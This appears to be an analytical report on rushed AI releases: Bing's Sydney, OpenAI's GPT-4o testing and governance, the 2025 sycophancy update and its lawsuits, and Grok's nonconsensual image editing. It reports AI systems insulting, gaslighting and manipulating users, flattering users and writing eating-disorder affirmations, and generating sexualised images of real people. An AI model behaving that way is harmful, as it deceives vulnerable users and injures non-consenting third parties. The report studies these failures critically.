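On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Bing chatbot named Sydney, posting replies that included "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). When the user asked how to give feedback, it answered, "I do not learn or change from your feedback ..." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found in this thread the same arguing and gaslighting that people were seeing in the public version. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

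The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its chatbot models to fix aggressive replies of this kind, some dating back to November. One forum post wouldn't prove that management knew about the fault, but this tuning shows that the company did. It may not have known how often the fault would appear. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes the complaints as concerning long conversations, which were one of the conditions that set off the fault.

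Microsoft's defence was that the model had changed. It told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing more than a year before, and that the lessons had informed its later work. If so, the company might have believed that a newer model no longer had the problem. To check, it would have needed to test that model in long conversations, where users had reported trouble.

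Microsoft launched Bing Chat even though OpenAI had advised it to go slowly, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023. According to The Siasat Daily's account of that report, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI pointed to the risks of rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, its next major model, and said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange replies.

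OpenAI's advice to delay Bing was correct, though it may not have been purely about safety. OpenAI was Microsoft's competitor as well as its supplier, and a delay would have left ChatGPT with less competition.

### The trial in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release or their use in a product. Microsoft says this was well before any regulation required it, and that GPT-4 went through the board's review.

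According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft ran it without clearance from the joint board. In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it, as Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports.

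Campbell was a witness for Musk, who was suing both companies, but her account agrees with the magazine's, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Both accounts are consistent with Microsoft's statement, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian trial and before the worldwide launch. But they seem to conflict with Microsoft's claim that Sydney ran on earlier models, unless the company tried more than one version in India.

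Fear of Google's response to ChatGPT cannot explain this trial, because the forum complaint shows that Microsoft was already exposing people to Sydney before ChatGPT was released and alarmed Google. The older rivalry in search may have made Microsoft impatient, but a company can also skip a review because the review is a nuisance and strangers will bear the consequences. Of everything in the Bing episode, the Indian trial fits the externality explanation best, because the people who took the risk had no say in it and did not know they were taking it.

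A review might not have stopped the trial or caught the fault. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in a deposition that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Lopatto (2026), who reported on the court case, takes this to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. Toner said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

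OpenAI was also badly placed to insist. According to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president, the goal people inside the company mentioned most in 2022 was $100m in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure before Microsoft would invest up to $10bn more. OpenAI could warn Microsoft about Bing, but it was asking Microsoft for money at the time, and Microsoft decided what went into its own search engine.

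### Rivalry or a fault nobody could fix?

Competition best explains the launch date. Microsoft said it wanted to be first, its chief executive described the launch as the start of a race, and the company went ahead even though its supplier had advised it to wait. Customers would also have paid to have the fault removed, since few people want a search engine that insults them. Under Qi's model, a firm without rivals would therefore have fixed such a fault before launch out of self-interest.

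Nobody has published the launch date Microsoft planned before ChatGPT came out, however, so it isn't clear whether the company brought the launch forward or refused to delay it. Google announced Bard only one day before the event, too late to have caused it. Nadella made his remarks about making Google dance after the launch, when he had a product to promote.

Technical difficulty explains why the fault existed. Microsoft had tried for months to eliminate the hostile replies, without success. After the launch, it took several more months before people could have long conversations without outbursts, and the chatbot still often gave wrong answers, as Business Today (2023) recounts from the *Journal*'s report.

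Some of the difficulty was arguably Microsoft's own choice. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT, which was better behaved. Johnson, in *Companies Are Being Reckless With AI*, suspects that, to save time and money, Microsoft skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. He admits this is speculation, because Microsoft did not publish its training methods. It's also possible that the company used the method but it worked less well on a newer model connected to live search results. Still, ChatGPT makes it doubtful that a hostile chatbot was the best anyone could build in early 2023.

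Microsoft could have protected users from most of the problem without solving it, by limiting conversations to five exchanges from the first day. It imposed that limit within days of the bad publicity. The limit required no scientific advance, only a willingness to offer a less impressive product, so technical difficulty can't explain why Microsoft launched without it. More likely, long conversations were much of what made the new Bing exciting, or management underestimated the problem.

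Bing Chat's release was less clearly early, in the sense used here, than the headlines suggest. Waiting a few months would probably have let Microsoft fix much of the fault, since a few months of work did so afterwards. But the known harm was modest. Some people had an upsetting conversation and others got wrong answers, while a limited group of users gained access to a new kind of search engine. The stronger reason to call the release early is that Microsoft gave strangers a previously unreleased model with a known tendency to manipulate people, and had no good way to tell how a vulnerable person would react.

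### What the public launch added

Bing Chat seems to support OpenAI's case for gradual release, because the public found the fault within days and Microsoft then reduced it.

But the trials in Asia had already exposed the problem while few people were affected, which is what advocates of gradual release say small steps should do. Digital Trends reports that Microsoft tested the chatbot in Indonesia as well as India, and the complaint of November 2022 included the insults, refusal of feedback and strange fixations that later became famous. Microsoft then released the chatbot more widely with the problem still there.

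Microsoft probably did learn something from the public launch. Many more people were now using the chatbot, some deliberately trying to unsettle it, and engineers would have learned more from these conversations about how the outbursts started and how common they were. Some of the later fixes may have depended on that information. But the speed of the response suggests that publicity mattered more than new information. Microsoft limited conversation length in response to a journalist's famous conversation with the chatbot, after a post on a support forum had not led it to do so.

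Microsoft could also learn from its chatbot Tay, which had failed badly in public in 2016. In *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, published three days after the Bing launch, Mollman (2023) partly credited that failure for Microsoft's lead over Google.

### What it cost Microsoft

Microsoft seems to have paid no fine or damages over Bing Chat's behaviour. According to a Fortune headline, it was making the chatbot easier to open by the end of February 2023, so the embarrassment hadn't persuaded it to pull back.

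The financial stakes were large by comparison. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that, in planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a $92bn return on its investments in OpenAI, which then came to about $13bn. That figure covers the whole partnership and not just Bing, but it suggests that a few weeks of bad press would have weighed little in the decision. Nadella told the jury in Musk's case that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

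The lack of a penalty fits the externality explanation but is weak evidence for it. Even under a perfect liability system, a company that does little lasting harm should not pay much. The people harmed were also mostly Bing's own users, who could go back to Google.

Being first by a few weeks apparently won Microsoft very little in search. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that Nadella later in 2023 attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance". That October, he testified in an antitrust case that AI could extend Google's lead in search. Competition could still explain the launch, since Microsoft acted on the advantage it expected.

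### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

Three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, the positions were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and on December 1 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He told employees to postpone plans for ads in ChatGPT and improve the models instead, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

The Verge reported that OpenAI also brought forward the launch of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to about December 9 because of pressure from competitors. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes the passage. The model came out on December 11. The report relies on an unnamed source, but it describes an original plan and a change of date because of rivals, and this kind of evidence is missing for Bing.

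OpenAI gave a different account. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, writes that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. Both accounts can be true. Ten days is far too short to develop a frontier model, so GPT-5.2 must have been well advanced when Altman declared the code red, which could have changed only the final stretch of work and the release date.

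Qi treats the episode as an example of preemption, but in Qi's own model a firm has no reason to hurry once its rival has launched, and Gemini 3 was already out. OpenAI more likely hurried because it could expect to lose business every week until it responded, given how quickly newer models take customers on OpenRouter. It may also have wanted to get ahead of the next launch by Google or Anthropic. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt the company less than he had feared, and that he expected to end the code red by January.

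No report of the episode describes OpenAI dropping a safety test or deciding to accept a known safety fault. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) says that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release, but their reason was to develop the model further. Qi says that management overruled such requests, and also quotes industry sources on models going to the public "without a lot of holding time".

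That holding time can matter even if a developer runs every planned test, because internal use can expose failures that the tests miss. Releasing GPT-5.2 up to three weeks earlier would have shortened that period. It is unknown whether anyone would have found a serious fault in those weeks.

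## GPT-4o, 2024 and 2025: who decides that testing is finished

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the main model behind ChatGPT. How long the company had tested it became a public issue, and several people involved in the tests talked to reporters. A year later, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, withdrew the update within days, and published a detailed account of why it had approved it.

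### A week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, staff test a new model for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A Safety Advisory Group then studies the results and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said safety staff felt pressured to meet a launch date that the leaders had already set, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

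A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the paper that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o the team had already tested. The team also did dry runs and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

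The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fallback plan gave OpenAI something to launch whatever the tests found. But the plan could help only if someone recognised a problem before the launch. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results, so if a worrying result had taken two weeks to understand, OpenAI would probably have understood it too late to use the plan.

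The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests. They objected that OpenAI was treating its new testing procedure as an afterthought, which would matter more with a more dangerous model. Nobody has shown that longer tests would have found a catastrophic risk in GPT-4o, so as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, its release was probably not early.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. It isn't clear why OpenAI's leaders chose that date. The parents of a teenager who died in 2025 allege in a lawsuit that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google. If internal documents confirm this, the launch would be a clear case of preemption.

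Days after the launch, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the team working on risks from far more advanced AI. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, had described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left in February 2024, so the pattern he described predated GPT-4o.

### Testing times after GPT-4o

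The preparedness team member said that after the GPT-4o launch the team told itself not to do it again, and the spokesperson promised more time in future. But in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testing times had shortened. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally took several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, and attributes the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

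A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, because automated tests are faster than human ones and a small update needs less checking than GPT-4 did. The testers' complaints are therefore more informative than the number of days spent testing. One current tester called the change "reckless".

Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept its promises. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the latest version of the Preparedness Framework. A former employee told the newsletter that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" even inside the company, so staff could not tell either.

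Ten days before the flattery update reached all users, OpenAI revised its safety framework, adding a clause about what it might do if a rival released a risky model. It also stopped testing models for mass manipulation before release, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Even if OpenAI had kept these tests, they might well have missed the flattery, because they look for things like political propaganda, not a chatbot that praises its user's business plan.

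### Whom the chief executive answers to

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later set up a business, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors. In principal-agent terms, the board is the principal, acting on behalf of the public, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, is its agent. Microsoft and other investors did not choose the directors, nor did employees with a financial stake, but Altman depended on both groups because the investors paid for the computing power and the employees could leave.

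Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. If that was true, he had no direct financial incentive like the executive's bonus in the earlier example, though a successful launch also brings influence and prestige.

The board saw little of what the company was doing. Helen Toner, then a director, learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", Lopatto reports. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that management had not told it about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The directors later dismissed Altman partly because of the unreviewed trial of GPT-4 in India, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit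 is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Murati's testimony was more serious. She said Altman once falsely told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct if it happened.

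These statements came from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit business, and some witnesses have their own interests. Murati now runs a competing company. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's case, as Tabios reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. But the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his colleagues.

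### The failed dismissal

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, had been considering the problem for about a year. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

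The board had the legal power to remove Altman as CEO, but could not use it without risking the company. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever changed his mind about removing Altman. Murati, who had complained about Altman herself, wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Employees had a financial reason to want the company to survive, but the board also handled the dismissal badly. Murati had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Without one, even an employee who cared mainly about safety had little reason to side with them.

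### Hidden information and open disagreement

The ChatGPT release shows a principal-agent problem, since management made a major decision without telling the board. If Murati's account is correct, the statement about the lawyers also shows this problem, because it would have helped a model bypass a check that OpenAI had set up. The failed dismissal shows that the problem was hard to correct even once the board knew.

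None of this proves that the releases were harmful, since a launch can be reasonable even when the chief executive withholds information about it from the board. Rosie Campbell, the former employee who testified about the Indian trial, accepted that the model was not a huge risk.

The hurried tests of GPT-4o look more like a disagreement about risk. The staff who wanted more time had told management, which knew how short the tests would be. No one in the *Post*'s account says Altman hid the schedule from the directors, who may have approved of it. Leike's resignation is also evidence of a dispute over priorities, but he was an employee, not a director.

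After 2023, however, the board's silence is harder to interpret. Directors who do not object may agree with the chief executive, or they may fear losing their seats, as happened to most of the directors who voted to remove him that year.

### What the restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI had originally proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted a revised plan in which the nonprofit keeps control.

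The restructuring gave investors a more ordinary stake and ended the cap on their returns, which OpenAI had once presented as a safeguard. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) puts Microsoft's share at 27%.

In return, OpenAI accepted the conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds.

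Much of this was already in place. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, four months after the launch of GPT-4o. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said management had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee acted.

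The two formal delays described in the testimony are at least some evidence that the nonprofit can impose its values on the business. This weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it do so.

The committee still depends on others for information. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives what its directors receive, including any further safety information. That would not have helped with ChatGPT, because management did not tell the directors either. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own.

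In September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others had to supervise a company that they helped to run. OpenAI had promised to have a second nonprofit director from outside the company's board within a year of the restructuring, but had not yet named one.

### How an update learned to flatter

The April 2025 update went wrong in a different way. OpenAI had no reason to expect a catastrophe, and the warning signs were vague. Its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one case reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote.

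Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and it can arise from the way developers train a chatbot. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, and trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores with several reward signals. These reflect things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so the weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

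The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often reveals a real mistake, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of its two scores.

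| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Flattering answers beat candid ones once the ratings count for more than a third of the score. If two changes each add 20 percentage points to that weight, a developer testing either one alone will see candid answers win, and flattering answers will win only when it combines them. OpenAI describes something similar in what it calls an early assessment. Its changes, which also included better use of memory and fresher data, each looked beneficial alone but may together have tipped the model towards flattery.

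OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, but it is weak evidence of whether months of such answers are good for them.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

Before release, OpenAI tested the model with sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for ways a malicious user might cause harm. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but not whether the model was too agreeable in ordinary conversation.

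OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. The company looked at thumbs-up ratings, direct comparisons of answers and how much people used the model, and the new version did well. But OpenAI had just trained it partly to earn a thumbs-up, and a model trained to please people would pass such a test whether or not its answers had improved.

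Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. No one explicitly reported flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these doubts, but launched it because users liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

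### A missing test and a bad decision

OpenAI had no test for flattery, even though people knew how to measure it. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that work part of the release process. Even a crude test could have helped, such as showing the model a bad plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the answers.

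OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. That partly explains why it gave such a test low priority. This misunderstanding of how people used the product is closer to the technical explanation than anything in the 2024 launch.

The decision to launch was a separate mistake. OpenAI knew that its testers were uneasy, but it had no test that could show whether they were right, and the A/B results would have looked good either way. It should have investigated further, especially since this was a routine update and users already had a working model.

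The warning was vague. Testers probably have a bad feeling about many versions that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. But OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to start testing for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the A/B tests look good.

Nothing in the review suggests that OpenAI rushed the update to beat a rival, or that management hid the testers' doubts from the board. The review leaves out who made the final decision and whether the Safety and Security Committee saw the update. The committee already had the power to stop the release. But OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security", and at the time the company treated a model's personality mainly as a question of product quality.

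The case also makes it harder to tell whether customers would pay for a fix. Bing's users disliked being insulted, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to stop it. ChatGPT's users rated individual flattering answers highly, then complained within days when they saw the pattern. A company that relies on those ratings will conclude that customers want flattery.

### The lawsuits

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over harm that they say GPT-4o caused. The law firm Edelson (2026), which represents plaintiffs, says it filed the first wrongful death case in August 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege that the model made him dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

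OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation.

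Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattery update, so that update cannot have contributed. If GPT-4o did harm him, the fault was in an earlier version, and withdrawing the update would not have removed it. More time for the catastrophic-risk tests in May 2024 would not necessarily have helped either, because those tests covered dangers such as biological weapons. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument if they can show that OpenAI also neglected tests of how the model treats vulnerable people over long conversations.

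In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases in San Francisco and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all of the cases concern deaths, and different plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking or worsened people's mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination means that the cases raise similar questions, not that either side is right.

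On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new lawsuits that it expected to join the coordinated ones. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In the other two, the plaintiffs say months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI is liable for any of these harms.

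If the plaintiffs win, damages would make OpenAI pay for some of the harm caused by its release decisions. But the first of these wrongful death cases was filed 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, and the company can dispute the cause of each death separately. The risk of lawsuits may still have affected its later decisions, though outsiders can't easily tell.

Most of the people in these cases used ChatGPT themselves, but Suzanne Adams is an exception. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, and the lawsuits allege that his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to both deaths. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case about Soelberg's suicide while a state court hears the one about his mother's killing. The ruling was procedural, and the courts have yet to decide whether ChatGPT played any part in either death.

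## Grok's image editing, 2025 and 2026: harm to people who are not customers

Unlike most of the people in the ChatGPT lawsuits, the people harmed by Grok's image editing had usually not chosen to use the chatbot. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and at the time it also owned the social network X. In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to create and edit images, and by the end of the month many were using them to undress strangers in photographs.

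Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to someone's photo and tell Grok how to change it, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same conversation. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* why this made abuse easier. Previously, someone who wanted a fake intimate picture of a real person had to find a specialised tool, upload a photo and then publish the result somewhere else. On X the photo was often already there, and a single request created and published the fake.

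Requests surged on December 31, when Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

### How many people it harmed

Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* examined 525,000 of these images. They used one AI model to find the pictures of women and another to identify which of those were sexual, and they checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

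The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research group that Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million sexualised images of men, women and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies a total of about 23,000. The sample was large enough that chance hardly affects the three million estimate, but the estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

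The larger uncertainty is about which images to count. CCDH included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photos or the requests, or determine whether the people pictured had consented. Some users were probably editing pictures of themselves.

Two smaller samples suggest that most of the images were not consensual. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, the Guardian reported. Later in the year, Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases of Grok producing an intimate image on request, and the user claimed to be the person pictured in only 57 of them. Even if only a tenth of the *Times*'s 1.8 million images were nonconsensual, Grok would have posted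 180,000 of them in nine days.

These harms are a clear externality. Some of the women had accepted X's terms by opening accounts, but that gave them no say in what Grok did with their photos. About a quarter of the targets in the later sample were private individuals, though the software that classified them was right about people's public roles only half the time.

### Could xAI have prevented it?

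This misuse was predictable. Websites for undressing people in photographs already existed, and one forum for fake sexual videos had 43,000 of them in 2023. Yet Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X did not mention Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had produced under European law. One of those reports called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a *Washington Post* report that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

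No published document shows that anyone warned management about this feature before the launch. But a company with so few safety staff was unlikely to produce such a warning, and a company has little reason to look for harm that falls mostly on other people.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine reporters after X had announced restrictions. They asked Grok to sexualise photos of people and often told it that the person did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, according to Malwarebytes, and with 29 of 43 in the second. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every one, The Independent reported.

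The reporters' test shows that refusing was technically possible, but it can't show how strict the rivals had been in December, because it was run after the scandal had alerted the whole industry. Virginia, which is suing Musk's companies, says most major developers had already designed their products to prevent such images.

Blocking every such image is harder. Three-quarters of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed combined at least two kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a new pose. A request to change the material of a dress looks harmless unless the filter also checks the photo and the earlier messages. After X banned edits that put real people in bikinis, Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Technical difficulty may explain some of the abuse that continued after January, but it can't explain why xAI launched the feature with so little protection.

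The release was probably early in the sense used here. X announced its main restrictions two weeks after the surge began, so a few weeks of work before the launch could have prevented much of the harm, and users would have lost little by waiting. But a delay would have helped only if xAI had used it to work on safeguards.

### Competition and the owner's preferences

No rival offered the kind of image editing that xAI's users were doing with Grok, so xAI did not have to match a competitor. There is also no sign that xAI hurried because it feared a rival would offer it first.

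Competition may have mattered in another way, because a company that is behind can look for customers whom the leaders turn away. Virginia makes this argument in its lawsuit, alleging that the companies removed standard safeguards "to push its lagging product" to tens of millions of new users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). xAI had always advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

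Even if Virginia is right, the strategy depended on an externality, because it would have been much less attractive if xAI were required to compensate the people in the pictures. The case resembles the version of Qi's model in which safety work doesn't increase sales, so a firm releases immediately whether or not it has a rival.

Musk may also want fewer restrictions on AI, whether or not that is profitable. The usual explanations leave this out because they assume that a firm pursues profit, or that its managers depart from what the owners want. But Musk was both xAI's chief executive and its main owner. In the earlier arithmetic, this preference adds to the gain from releasing now, even if it earns the firm nothing.

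Musk's preference for few restrictions is hard to separate from xAI's business, because xAI was also selling the lack of restrictions. French prosecutors suspected in March 2026 that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. The evidence for a preference would be stronger if Musk had kept a feature that clearly lost money. Instead, he accepted limits in January, within days of regulators getting involved. His preferences may well have shaped Grok, but other people bore the harm, and he might have given up those preferences sooner if the harm had fallen on xAI.

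### What it has cost the company

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the weekend in between. California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14, the European Commission opened one on January 26, and Britain's privacy regulator followed on February 3.

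The British and European cases have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in mid-October, without provisional findings. That month Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks. Ofcom can fine the company up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission's investigation had also not reached a decision by early December.

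Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service, but only while the service is still breaking the rules. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) suggests removing this condition. A company can currently avoid a block by fixing the problem once a regulator notices, which gives it little reason to fix it before release.

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, including xAI under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, so 10,000 violations would cost $25m. It also wants the companies to give up their profits from the violations. The company replied that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool.

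The two states are suing on behalf of consumers. Virginia's main complaint is that the companies misled people about the safeguards meant to keep them from seeing such images. Consumer law does not obviously protect someone who has never used X but appears in one of the images, and penalties paid to a state do not compensate her.

It is unclear whether X lost advertisers over the images, but its traffic went up. On January 6, its head of product said the previous days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and other news may explain the rise.

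### Did xAI change its behaviour?

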